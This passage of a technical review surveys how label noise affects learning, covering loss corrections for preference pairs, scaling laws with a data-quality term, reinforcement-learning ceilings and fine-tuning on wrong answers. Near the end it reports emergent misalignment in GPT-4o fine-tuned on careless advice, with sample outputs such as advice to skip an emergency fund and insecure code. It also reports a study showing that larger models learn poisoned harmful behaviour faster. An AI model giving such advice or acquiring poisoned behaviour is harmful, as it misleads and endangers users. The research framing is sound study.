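*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) extends the correction to labels with many possible values by inverting a matrix of error rates. It notes that the corrected loss can be negative, which is a bigger problem for large networks than for the simple classifiers in the original theory. With the usual logarithmic loss, a network that can memorise its training set can push the corrected loss towards minus infinity by becoming increasingly confident in every recorded label, including wrong ones.

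Wang and colleagues avoid this with a different correction for preference pairs. Writing Δ for the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, their loss is

−log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], where a = e/(1 − e)

Up to a constant, this is the ordinary loss with e + (1 − 2e)p in place of p. The model is trained to predict the noisy labels, so its scores can match the clean preferences. The early work on learning from comparisons used the same idea when it assumed a 10% chance that a rater chose at random. The loss on any pair cannot exceed log((1 − e)/e), and pairs where the model's scores strongly contradict the label have almost no influence on training. This protects the model from mislabelled pairs, but it also weakens the effect of correct labels where the model is confidently wrong.

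Both corrections need the error rate, which developers rarely know. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this the bottleneck in practice. Wang and colleagues treat the error rate, *a*, as a setting to tune and prove that guessing too high is harmless. Their proof assumes that every pair has a definite right answer, so that all disagreement is noise. Without that assumption, guessing too high can seriously distort the result. For example, people's preferences might divide 60 to 40, with no errors in the labels. If the developer assumes 40% noise, the formula 0.6 = 0.4 + 0.2p gives p = 1, which wrongly implies that everyone has the same preference.

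The corrected loss still did well in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They trained reward models on existing preference data with extra flips, used each to choose the best of 20 answers, and had GPT-5 compare the choice with the starting model's default answer. With Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, on HH-RLHF, the ordinary loss won 63.4% of comparisons with no added flips and 43.9% with 40% added. The corrected loss won 67.6% and 58.2%. When random flips are added to labels that already contain some, the two values of (1 − 2e) multiply. If a quarter of the original labels were randomly wrong, adding 40% flips would bring the total to 45%, and learning would take 100 times as many labels as with clean data under the basic theory. Win rates fell for both methods, as the theory would suggest, but they fell less for the corrected loss.

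### When noise changes the slope

So far, random noise has mostly multiplied the cost of each gain. In the kernel regression theory of Cui and colleagues, it also changes how fast the error falls, from n^(−k) to n^(−k/(1+k)) as data grows, even with the best complexity penalty. The value of k depends on the task. Their model breaks the data into infinitely many directions, with the j-th direction having variance j^(−b). A large b means that the data varies mainly along a few directions. A second number, r, measures how closely the function to be learned lines up with those main directions. Together these two numbers set the exponent:

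k = 2b · min(r, 1)

With few examples, the model fits the main directions well and absorbs the noise in minor ones that hardly affect its predictions. The switch comes when further progress requires learning those minor directions too, because the noise makes them harder to learn.

Up to constant factors, the fast phase lasts until n reaches v^(−2/k), where v is the standard deviation of the noise. The slow phase holds once n passes the larger of v^(−2/k) and v^(−2). The table applies these formulas with v = 0.1.

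| k | Later exponent | Error cut from 100 times the data, early | The same, late | Switch near n = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 100-fold | 10-fold | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 10-fold | 4.6-fold | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.6-fold | 1.5-fold | 10^20 |

Noise does the most damage to tasks that would otherwise be learned quickly. When progress is already slow, the switch comes extremely late and makes little difference. If post-training curves are as shallow as the one in the last row, random noise would barely change their slope.

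This is compatible with van Rooyen and Williamson's finding that noise doesn't change the rate, because the settings differ. Their learner picks from a fixed set of rules, and their 1/√n rate already allows for clean labels that the input doesn't fully determine. Cui and colleagues' learner keeps learning finer detail, and its clean labels follow exactly from the input. A maths problem with one answer is closer to Cui and colleagues' setting. If careful judges split 60 to 40 on a comparison, its label is already noisy before any rater makes a mistake, so random flips make less difference.

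Cui and colleagues add Gaussian noise to numerical labels, which isn't the same as flipping a choice. *Error Rates for Kernel Classification under Source and Capacity Conditions* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2022) uses binary labels instead. It adds noise to an underlying score and uses the sign of the result as the label, so errors cluster on close calls. Error measured on these noisy labels levels off above zero, at 25% if the noise has the same variance as the true score and at 17% if it has a third of that variance. The true function has the same error rate on such labels, so this is another ceiling created by noisy test labels. The excess error above the plateau keeps falling towards zero.

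The extra error even falls at a steeper rate with noise than without it. For a max-margin classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, the exponent with b = 2 and a smooth target is 0.5 without noise and 0.67 with it. Noise makes labels next to the true boundary close to random, so slightly misplacing the boundary adds very little error there. The steeper exponent therefore comes partly from scoring against noisy labels, and it doesn't mean that noise helps learning.

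### Models that memorise wrong labels

These favorable results don't hold if the learner copies every label it has seen. For example, one method answers each new question with the label of the most similar training question. If the right answers are clear-cut and e is 25%, this method is wrong on about 25% of new questions, even with unlimited data. With the same labels, a majority vote among the 15 most similar questions lowers the error to about 1.7%, because it averages out most of the label errors.

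The complexity penalty does this averaging in kernel regression. The plateau that Cui and colleagues found under a weak penalty appears when the penalty shrinks faster than n^(−b) as data grows. If the penalty shrinks more slowly than n^(−b/(1+k)), noise never affects the rate of learning, but the penalty itself limits the model. The best penalty shrinks at exactly the rate n^(−b/(1+k)).

Statisticians long expected that a model with enough parameters to fit every training label would do badly on new data. In the late 2010s, researchers found that test error often peaks around that size and then falls again in larger models, a pattern called double descent. Cui and colleagues describe a version of this pattern that appears as the amount of training data grows. With a finite number of features, an unpenalised classifier's error falls, levels off, rises as the number of examples approaches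 the number of features, and then drops towards zero. The second drop doesn't happen if the number of features is infinite. The plateau appears even when all the labels are correct, because forcing a linear function to output exactly +1 or −1 acts like noise.

Fitting wrong labels may harm very large models more than double descent once suggested. In image experiments by Xue and colleagues, enough label noise made test loss rise again in the widest networks, after the second descent.

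In preference training, the ordinary loss further encourages memorisation. Wang and colleagues point out that its gradient is largest on the pairs where the model's ranking disagrees most with the label, and these often include mislabelled pairs. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the model has already learned to score the better answer 3 points higher. Each wrong label then produces a gradient about 20 times as large as each right one, and the wrong labels supply over two thirds of the total. A model that can't distinguish the mislabelled pairs from the others settles at the compressed gap of 2.2, while one with enough capacity to memorise can fit each wrong label separately.

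Repeated passes over the data give a model more chances to fit the wrong labels. The multiplier 1/(1 − 2e)² applies to independent labels, and a second pass repeats the first pass's errors. Ten passes over 10,000 labels provide no more evidence about what people prefer than the labels already contain, but they can still help because one pass may not be enough to extract that evidence. Cui and colleagues cite earlier proofs that stochastic gradient descent, the standard step-by-step training method, can reach the best possible rate on noisy data without an explicit penalty, in one pass or several.

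Early stopping works in these cases because training tends to fit broad patterns before individual exceptions. Im and Li rely on early stopping in their theory of preference optimisation, which covers training only while the loss is within a constant factor of its starting value. The flip rates that their guarantee tolerates imply nearly the same increase in the number of labels needed as the simple flip calculation. The guarantee does not cover a model trained until it has fitted every pair.

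### Questions where most labels are wrong

If label errors cluster on certain questions, an average error rate below 50% does not guarantee that more labels will lead to the right answer on every question. They will if every question has a 10% error rate. But the average is also 10% if nine tenths of the questions have a 4% error rate and the remaining tenth have a 64% error rate. Most of the labels on that tenth are wrong, so the accuracy of a learner that follows the labels closely levels off at 90%.

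A cruder learner that can't distinguish the hard questions from the easy ones might do better, because it applies one rule to all of them and the correct rule matches 90% of the labels. A larger model, or the same model with more data, may learn to recognise the hard questions and reproduce the raters' usual mistake on them. In theory, then, scale can make performance worse under input-dependent noise, but the theory gives no reason to think this is common.

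In the worst case, an adversary chooses which labels to corrupt. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) summarises results from the 1990s showing that no learning method can then get its error rate essentially any lower than the noise rate. A misconception shared by raters can concentrate their errors in a similar way, even though raters are not adversaries.

Loss correction can in principle handle error rates that vary between questions. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) describes the same kind of correction with a separate matrix of error rates for each input. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) treats Natarajan and colleagues' formula as the special case for error rates that don't depend on the input. Wang and colleagues show that a single setting is enough for preference pairs if it covers the highest error rate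 on any pair, but they require every rate to be below 50% and every preference to be certain.

A developer could correct even a 64% error rate if they knew about it, since reversing the labels would leave only 36% of them wrong. But the developer can't tell from the labels alone. A wins 36% of the comparisons if A is the right answer and raters err 64% of the time, or if B is the right answer and raters err 36% of the time. More labels from the same raters can't distinguish these two cases, so the developer needs another source of information, such as experts who recheck a sample of the hard questions.

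## Scaling laws that include data quality

A scaling law fitted to real training runs can show whether label noise slows the gains from scale or caps them. This requires runs at several noise levels and a formula that lets noise change both the loss floor and how quickly loss approaches it.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, fitted a law that keeps floor and approach apart. A safety probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, for example to flag harmful requests. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 models, with 32 to a million labels for each, and measured an error that runs from 0.5 (chance) to 0 (perfect). For probes that tell true statements from false ones in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with N billion parameters and D labels, they found

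error(N, D) = F + (0.5 − F) · 3,400 / (3,400 + D√N), where F = 0.15 · N^(−0.22)

The floor F depends only on model size and is about 0.098 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Once that model's probe has a million labels, more labels can reduce error by only about 0.0005, while doubling the model's size reduces it by about 0.014. The gain from adding labels is therefore capped at a given model size, and a larger model lowers the floor. The law has no term for wrong labels, so it doesn't show which part of it they would change.

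### A law with a quality term

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to the standard pretraining law:

L(N, D, Q) = A/N^α + B/(D^β · Q^γ) + E

L is the loss on held-out text, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor on that loss. Q is the share of training samples left uncorrupted, so Q is 1 for clean data.

They set Q by deliberately damaging the data. In English-to-German translation, they replaced half the tokens in each chosen sample with blank padding. In language modelling on web text, they replaced half with random tokens. They damaged between none and half of the samples, at three dataset sizes, and ran every combination three times, for 63 runs per task.

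Because D^β · Q^γ = (D · Q^(γ/β))^β, the fitted exponents imply that the effective amount of data is D · Q^(γ/β). Keeping the loss the same as at Q = 1 therefore takes Q^(−γ/β) times as much data.

| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Data needed at Q = 0.75 | At Q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 1.22 times | 1.62 times |
| Language modelling | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 1.34 times | 2.02 times |

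For example, if a quarter of a source's documents are damaged, a developer needs about 1.34 billion tokens from it to reach the same loss as with a billion tokens of clean web text.

Subramanyam and colleagues conclude that effective data falls less than proportionally with quality, because γ is below 1 in both tasks. But effective data depends on quality raised to the power γ/β, so their conclusion holds only for translation. In language modelling, the fall is almost exactly proportional, so a damaged document was worth about as much as no document. In translation, a damaged sentence pair was worth roughly a quarter of a clean one, possibly because padding removes information without adding anything false.

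Flipped labels reduce the effective amount of data much more than garbled web text does. For random flips at rate e, the effective fraction of labels is (1 − 2e)², which the paper approximates as Q². The approximation is poor. When Q is 0.75, the true fraction is 25%, not 56%, and when Q is 0.5, it is zero. The trade-off between quality and quantity for garbled web text is therefore no guide to the trade-off for preference pairs.

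### Whether noise can raise the floor

Q appears only in the data term of this law. For any Q above zero, that term approaches zero as D grows, so the loss approaches A/N^α + E however noisy the data is. The absence of a noise-dependent cap on the gains from data is therefore an assumption of the formula, not an experimental finding. If E depended on Q, the law would predict such a cap.

Subramanyam and colleagues defend their choice by plotting the extra loss from noise against Q^(−γ) − 1. At each dataset size, the points fall close to a straight line through the origin. A floor that rose in proportion to Q^(−γ) − 1 would also produce straight lines, so the plot doesn't rule one out. A better test is whether the extra loss shrinks with more data as fast as the law predicts. The table uses their published losses to run this test, comparing half-damaged data with clean data.

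| Task | Training tokens | Extra loss, measured | Extra loss, predicted by the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language modelling | 0.1 billion | 0.298 | 0.310 |
| Language modelling | 1 billion | 0.129 | 0.125 |
| Language modelling | 10 billion | 0.087 | 0.050 |
| Translation | 37 million | 0.246 | 0.228 |
| Translation | 73 million | 0.223 | 0.192 |
| Translation | 147 million | 0.110 | 0.161 |

In language modelling, the extra loss at 10 billion tokens is about 70% larger than predicted, and repeated runs differ by far less. Measured against a curve through the clean runs, half-damaged data was worth half as much clean data at the two smaller dataset sizes, but only a third as much at the largest. Either a higher loss floor or a flatter slope would produce this pattern. In translation, the law errs in the opposite direction, though the data covers only a fourfold range. I don't think these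 experiments settle where Q belongs. They also used one model size per task, so they can't show whether noise hurts larger models more or less.

In theory, the floor should rise somewhat, because a model with unlimited data learns the distribution it was trained on, damage included. When half the documents have half their tokens replaced, a quarter of all tokens are random. If the model could not recognise damaged documents, it would assign about a quarter of its probability to random tokens, and its loss on clean text would stay about 0.29 (−ln 0.75) too high however much data it had. The measured gap fell to 0.087, so the model must have recognised many damaged documents from context. A plausible wrong answer in a fine-tuning set may be harder to recognise than a page of random tokens.

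Even a floor of this kind doesn't necessarily limit accuracy, since the most likely token usually stays the same. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) identifies the floor as the uncertainty about the target that remains once the input is known. Noisy test labels add to this uncertainty, so they can raise the measured floor without making the model any worse.

Other pretraining laws have similar limitations. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats quality as the amount of information in each token, and loss as a power of the total information. Its law predicted the loss of models of up to 7 billion parameters with an average error of 0.15%, so it's useful for choosing data, but it can't reveal a cap because it has no floor. It does account for repetition. In one comparison, a model that saw the best 5% of its data about 16 times did as well early on as one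 that saw it about 10 times, then improved more slowly and finished worse.

Noise can also make training diverge, an effect that no multiplier on the data describes. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) found that, at a fixed share of noise, training diverged more often in larger models. Depth mattered much more than width, and a 35-layer model diverged in 15% of runs with only 5% noise. The noise consisted of random tokens intended to destabilise training, so ordinary labelling mistakes may be far less dangerous.

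All these laws also assume that quality stays fixed as data grows. In the theoretical paper *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, Yang (2025) finds a statistical error that scales as the noise variance divided by the number of examples. If the variance grows in proportion to the dataset, adding data no longer reduces this error. A developer could reach this limit by buying ever cheaper labels to get more of them, although better labels would remove it.

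### Fine-tuning data

The evidence for the Q law comes entirely from pretraining, where the text is highly redundant. No comparable law seems to exist yet for supervised fine-tuning. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a typical formula, L(D) = C · D^(−β) + E, which has a floor (E) but no term for data quality. For preference data, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) fits a law under different amounts of noise, but that law describes optimisation against a reward model.

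Some experiments compare data quality with quantity without fitting a scaling law. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) tested fine-tuning on solutions to mathematics problems. Choosing 1,000 examples similar to the hard test questions raised accuracy on those questions by 5 points compared with 1,000 random examples, while doubling the dataset to 2,000 raised it by 7. But quality meant similarity to the test in this experiment, and the training data was not filtered for wrong answers.

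Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, come closest to measuring how label errors trade off against dataset size. They fine-tuned a 395-million-parameter model that picks from a list of options, such as which department should handle a support ticket. A language model had written the 2,818 training examples. Khan and Misri trained on clean subsets of various sizes, then on the full set with some labels replaced, and always tested on unaltered labels. Matching each noisy run's score to the curve of scores from the clean subsets gives the number of clean examples that would do as well.

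| Errors in the full training set | Accuracy | Clean examples for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | 2,818 |
| 20%, random wrong option | 83.5% | about 1,150 |
| 40%, random wrong option | 78.2% | about 480 |
| 20%, the most easily confused option | 79.5% | about 550 |

Random errors in 20% of labels reduced performance about as much as discarding 60% of the data. When the errors always went to the most tempting wrong option, the same error rate reduced it about as much as discarding 80%. This supports the general worry about systematic errors. Random errors in 10% of labels caused no detectable loss, though the result is consistent with a loss of up to 1.7 points. The data-loss equivalents are rough because each noisy condition was run only once, and two runs on clean subsets of the same small size differed by more than 2 points.

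Khan and Misri added errors only to the full set, so we can't tell from their study whether noise lowered the ceiling. Even the ceiling without added errors is unclear. Their fitted curve levels off at 99.9% accuracy, but a second language model agreed with the test labels only 96.5% of the time, which suggests that a score near 100% isn't attainable.

### A ceiling for reinforcement learning

For reinforcement learning, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of held-out mathematics questions that a model solves after C hours of processor time:

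R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steep the climb is. With the paper's preferred recipe, an 8-billion-parameter model had an A of 61%, a C_mid of about 2,500 hours and a B of 1.92, so it would make 93% of its eventual gain in 10,000 hours. In this law, a change that only slows training changes B or C_mid, while one that limits the score the model can eventually reach lowers A.

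Besides numerical precision, several design choices changed the ceiling, A. Raising the batch from 768 answers to 2,048 lifted it from 61% to 64.5%, as did allowing answers of about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000. A larger model reached 71%. Changing the loss function also raised the ceiling substantially. The number of answers per question made little difference at a fixed total batch size. Three repeats of one recipe gave ceilings within about 1.5 points of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences under 2 points as noise.

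Some of these effects depended on the rest of the recipe. After Khatri and colleagues combined their best settings, they undid each one in turn, including the precision fix that had added 9 points. Each time, the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling stayed within the 2-point margin. The effect of label noise might also depend on the recipe.

They compared recipes on the same mathematics questions with the same answer keys. Because they did not vary label quality, their results neither support nor rule out a ceiling set by wrong keys. Their 1,000 validation questions also came from the training dataset, so any wrong keys would lower the validation score as well as affect training. An experiment on noisy keys would need a clean validation set to separate the two effects.

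### Telling a ceiling from a slow climb

The estimate of A is only trustworthy if the run gets close to it. Suppose two training runs start at 20% and follow the S-shaped law with B at 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 2,000 hours, and the other has a ceiling of 80% and a C_mid of 3,400. (The numbers are invented.)

| Hours | Score, ceiling of 60% | Score, ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 24.4% | 24.1% |
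| 500 | 28.0% | 27.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 33.6% |
| 10,000 | 53.3% | 64.8% |
| 100,000 | 59.2% | 78.0% |

Up to 1,000 hours, the scores differ by at most about a third of a point, a gap that ordinary variation between runs would hide. If the run with the lower ceiling had noisy labels, a team that stopped at 1,000 hours would conclude that the noise was harmless.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, ran into this problem when they trained small models on chess puzzles. They warn that identifying the ceiling reliably requires runs long enough to reach saturation. Of the model sizes they trained with reinforcement learning, only the smallest, at 20 million parameters, produced enough data to determine the S-shaped fit. For the others they fitted a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which can't be used to estimate a ceiling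 because it adds the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute, without limit.

The choice of formula matters even in long runs. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law with a ceiling to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run. The fit predicted an eventual score of 100% when they left out the first 1,500 hours, and 74% when they left out the first 5,000. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% both times, and the run leveled off near 65%. This kind of sensitivity is common. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed more than 50 papers on scaling and found that most leave out details needed to reproduce their fits.

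*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that a good fit is weak evidence for a formula. It compares the S-shaped curve with the straight line on two runs, one trained on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. Over the first 200 steps, both formulas fitted very well and were often nearly indistinguishable. The researchers then extended the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included code levelled off.

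## Fine-tuning models of different sizes on wrong answers

In supervised fine-tuning, the training loss is the same function whether the example answer is right or wrong:

−Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th token of the example answer, and p is the probability the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. Unlike a preference pair, each example has only one answer, so training can lower the loss only by making that answer more likely.

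As in preference training, wrong labels have the largest effect on a model that already gives the right answer a high probability. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a 95% probability as the capital of Australia, and treat each city's name as one token. A training example labeled "Canberra" raises the model's raw score for that name in proportion to 0.05 (one minus its probability), while one labeled "Sydney" lowers the score in proportion to 0.95. At that probability, one wrong example offsets 19 correct ones.

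The imbalance shrinks as the model's probabilities change. If a tenth of the examples about this fact give "Sydney" as the answer, training moves the model's probability for "Sydney" towards 10% and no further. A model that always gives its most likely answer will still output "Canberra".

Wrong answers do less harm when they differ from one another. If the wrong answer is always "Sydney", the correct answer, "Canberra", is no longer the most common once more than half the examples are wrong. If the errors are spread evenly over ten cities, "Canberra" stays the most common until about 91% of the examples are wrong.

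Most tokens in a long answer with an error may be fine. A biography with one false date still provides good examples of grammar and structure. But the model learns to predict every token after the error from a context that includes it, so a flawed mathematics solution also trains the model to continue from a false step.

### Random errors in three models

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) measured how much random errors in fine-tuning data hurt the performance of GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Alibaba's Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Meta's Llama-2 (7 billion). For sentiment classification, the researchers flipped the labels of reviews between positive and negative. They replaced correct answers with answers from other questions for question answering, and correct translations with unrelated French sentences for English-to-French translation. All test labels were clean.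 The scores below are accuracy for sentiment, word overlap with the right answer (F1) for questions, and similarity to a reference translation (BLEU) for translation.

| Task | Model | Before fine-tuning | No errors | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-2 | 0.1 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| Sentiment | Qwen2 | 70.0 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment | Llama-2 | 1.1 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
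| Questions | GPT-2 | 8.1 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| Questions | Qwen2 | 41.0 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| Questions | Llama-2 | 20.0 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation | GPT-2 | 0.3 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| Translation | Qwen2 | 18.3 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| Translation | Llama-2 | 16.6 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Even with 40% of the answers wrong, fine-tuning beat no fine-tuning in eight of the nine cases. The exception was Qwen2 on sentiment, which fell from 70.0 to 57.7. Much of the benefit probably came from learning the expected form of an answer, which models can learn from wrong labels as well as from right ones. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 and Llama-2 had accuracies near zero on a two-way question, which suggests that they were not answering in the required form.

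The translation results fit the point about scattered errors. The wrong translations were unrelated French sentences with little in common, and the two larger models lost less than 5% of their scores. The sentiment task has only one possible wrong label, so flipping 40% of the labels leaves the right one ahead by 60 to 40, and all three models dropped sharply between 30% and 40%. Question answering fits less well, because its wrong answers were also scattered but Qwen2 lost more than a quarter of its score.

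The table only loosely supports the researchers' conclusion that noise hurt smaller models more on sentiment and translation, and larger models more on questions. At 40% noise, Qwen2 lost more than twice as much on sentiment as the smaller GPT-2. Llama-2 did much better on questions with 40% of answers wrong than with 30%, and it scored higher on sentiment with 30% wrong than with none. Such reversals suggest that results vary widely between runs, and the only task score the researchers checked with extra random seeds was Llama-2's on sentiment at 40%. The three models also come from different families with different pretraining data, so they differ in more than size.

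The researchers also updated all of GPT-2's parameters but trained only small added modules, called LoRA adapters, in the other two models. This difference in method probably matters little here, because GPT-2 scored 73.9 with adapters and 75.5 without them on sentiment at 40% noise.

Errors in the prompts did much less damage than errors in the answers, which the models learn to produce. Adding typing mistakes to up to 40% of the reviews changed sentiment accuracy by less than half a point in every model. In earlier work on translation, which *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites, Zhu and colleagues (2024) also found corrupted references more damaging than corrupted inputs.

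These results may understate the harm from real label noise. Another paper cited there, by a different Zhu and colleagues (2022), found that BERT, an older language model, tolerated artificial random errors but lost substantially more performance under realistic errors that depended on the input. Khan and Misri's results on tempting wrong options also suggest that realistic errors do more harm than random ones.

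### Wrong advice in GPT-4o

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, used mistakes more like those a person might make. In each run, they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples from one field (code, finance, health or law), with between 10% and 90% of the answers wrong. The errors were obvious in some runs and subtle in others. A language model graded each fine-tuned model's answers to about 100 new questions in the same field. The table shows how many answers were graded poor or dangerous after training on obvious errors.

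| Wrong training answers | Code | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

According to the paper's abstract, 10 to 25% wrong data "dramatically" degrades performance in the field, but the results section describes the effect as insignificant. The table supports the results section, at least for bad answers.

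The number of answers graded excellent rather than good fell sharply at 10% wrong data, from 89 to 16 in finance, from 92 to 42 in health, and from 78 to 9 in law. But the wrong answers may not have caused the drop, because if they had, adding more of them should have deepened it. The counts barely changed between 10% and 25% wrong data (they were 14, 44 and 5 at 25%), and the finance count was still 17 at 50%.

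Fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause, perhaps because the training answers were shorter or plainer than GPT-4o's own. A run on entirely correct answers would show whether this is right, but Ouyang, T and Jin did not include one. Their "100% correct" point is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

The paper does not say whether the wrong answers are wrong in the same direction. Sample outputs from the models trained on 90% wrong data suggest that they are, because nearly all of them play down a risk. One tells a future parent to skip the emergency fund, another says a driver can't lose their licence for a first drunk-driving offence, and a third says a drooping eyelid doesn't need a doctor unless it becomes painful. The sample code also leaves a database open to attack.

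A shared direction would explain why the damage spread beyond the training topic. Carelessness about risk can apply to almost any question, whereas unrelated factual mistakes would give a model no common habit to carry over. After training on 90% wrong financial advice, the model gave harmful answers to 22.5% of questions unrelated to finance when the errors were obvious and 38.9% when they were subtle. With 75% wrong data, the rates were 9.5% and 5%, and with 50% or less, both were zero. Researchers call this spread emergent misalignment. However, the models trained on bad code gave no harmful answers to the unrelated questions at any error rate.

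It would also help explain the steep rise between 50% and 75% wrong data. The evaluation used each model's most likely output, which should switch from careful to careless advice at around the point where careless examples outnumber careful ones. If the errors were scattered, good advice should remain the most likely output up to a higher share of wrong data. The switch came later with subtle errors. At 75% wrong data, only 3 of 50 finance answers were bad, compared with 57 of 98 for obvious errors. The grader may have missed some subtle mistakes, but it could recognise many of them, since it marked about two thirds of the finance answers as bad at 90% wrong data.

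These results don't establish 50% as a safe limit. GPT-4o already answered at least 96% of the questions acceptably, so it had little to learn from the correct examples, which mainly offset the wrong ones. A model learning something new would not start with this ability. The study also used only one model and one dataset size, so it can't show whether a larger model, or more data with the same share of careless advice, would reduce the harm.

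### More pretraining and random flips

One kind of scale can be tested more cleanly in a theoretical model. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) describes a model small enough to solve approximately, with separate stages for pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

Each input is a list of D random numbers. A fraction ρ of the input directions carry useful signal and have variance 1, while the rest are irrelevant and have a smaller variance, Δ. Pretraining uses N unlabeled inputs to train a simple network to compress each one to ρD numbers and reconstruct it, so the network keeps the directions that vary most. With few inputs, it also keeps some irrelevant variation. The ratio α = N/D therefore determines how good the pretrained representation is.

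In fine-tuning, a fixed "teacher" sorts new inputs into two classes using all of the signal. A "student" receives only the compressed input and learns to match the teacher's labels, updating its weights whenever its prediction differs from the recorded label. Each recorded label is flipped with probability ε, regardless of the input. The compression stays frozen, which is a simplification, but *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* gives it some support. Noisy training in that paper mostly changed the layers holding task-specific information and left the early layers largely unchanged.

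With clean labels, the student's final error falls in proportion to α^(−1/2), so four times as much pretraining data halves it. With flipped labels, the result depends on how the student learns. Patel and colleagues first fix the overall size of its weights and choose the best learning rate at every step, and find that the lasting extra error from any given flip rate also shrinks as pretraining improves.

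An appendix gives a very different result for a student whose weights can grow freely and whose learning rate is constant. For large α, its final error is approximately

error = arccos[(1 − 2ε)(1 − A/α)] / π, where A = (1 − ρ)Δ² / (1 − Δ)²

As α grows, the A/α term disappears but the 1 − 2ε factor remains. With the paper's usual settings (ρ = 0.2 and Δ = 0.1), 10 pretraining examples per dimension give a final error of about 1.4% with clean labels and 14.4% with 5% flips. With 1,000 per dimension, the error falls to about 0.1% with clean labels but stays at 14.4% with 5% flips. With 20% flips, it levels off at 29.5%. Wrong labels therefore cap the gains from pretraining data, at an error rate well above the share of labels that are wrong.

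The learning rate does not appear in the formula, so a smaller constant rate wouldn't lower the floor. The student's weights would settle at a smaller size, and each wrong label would still change their direction by the same amount. Lowering the rate during training, however, reduces the effect of later mistakes. Developers commonly do this, so real fine-tuning is probably closer to the favourable case. But Patel and colleagues choose each step's rate to maximise accuracy on the true labels, which a developer could only estimate from a clean test set. As in Cui and colleagues' kernel theory, whether random noise sets a cap depends on the training method.

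Reinforcement learning can also overcome the limits of noisy fine-tuning in this model. At a flip rate of 30%, pretraining followed only by fine-tuning works better than pretraining followed only by reinforcement learning when compute is scarce, but worse when compute is plentiful. Using all three stages works best. However, the comparison favours reinforcement learning because its rewards contain no errors.

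Patel and colleagues tested one prediction on a real language model with a billion parameters and found that it improved faster early in reinforcement learning if it had some fine-tuning first. They did not test label noise on this model. Also, α does not represent model size, because the compressed representation has the same width regardless of the amount of pretraining data.

### Larger models and consistently bad examples

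One experiment suggests that some bad training examples can do more harm to larger models. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At most 2% of the training examples showed harmful or biased behaviour. On average, larger models picked up the behaviour faster. After five passes over the data, this trend was statistically significant for two of the three kinds of bad example and in the same direction for the third.

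The exception was Google's Gemma 2 family, in which larger versions probably learned less of the bad behaviour. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was more susceptible than other models of similar size, so the trend may reflect that model's weakness rather than the robustness of the larger ones. All of these models are now old, so the result is more useful as evidence about a mechanism than as a forecast for current systems.

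One explanation they suggest is that larger models need fewer examples to learn a pattern (sample efficiency). Another is that fine-tuning removes safety training more easily from larger models. They propose checking whether size speeds up the learning of harmful behaviour more than that of harmless behaviour. If sample efficiency is the whole explanation, size should speed up both equally.

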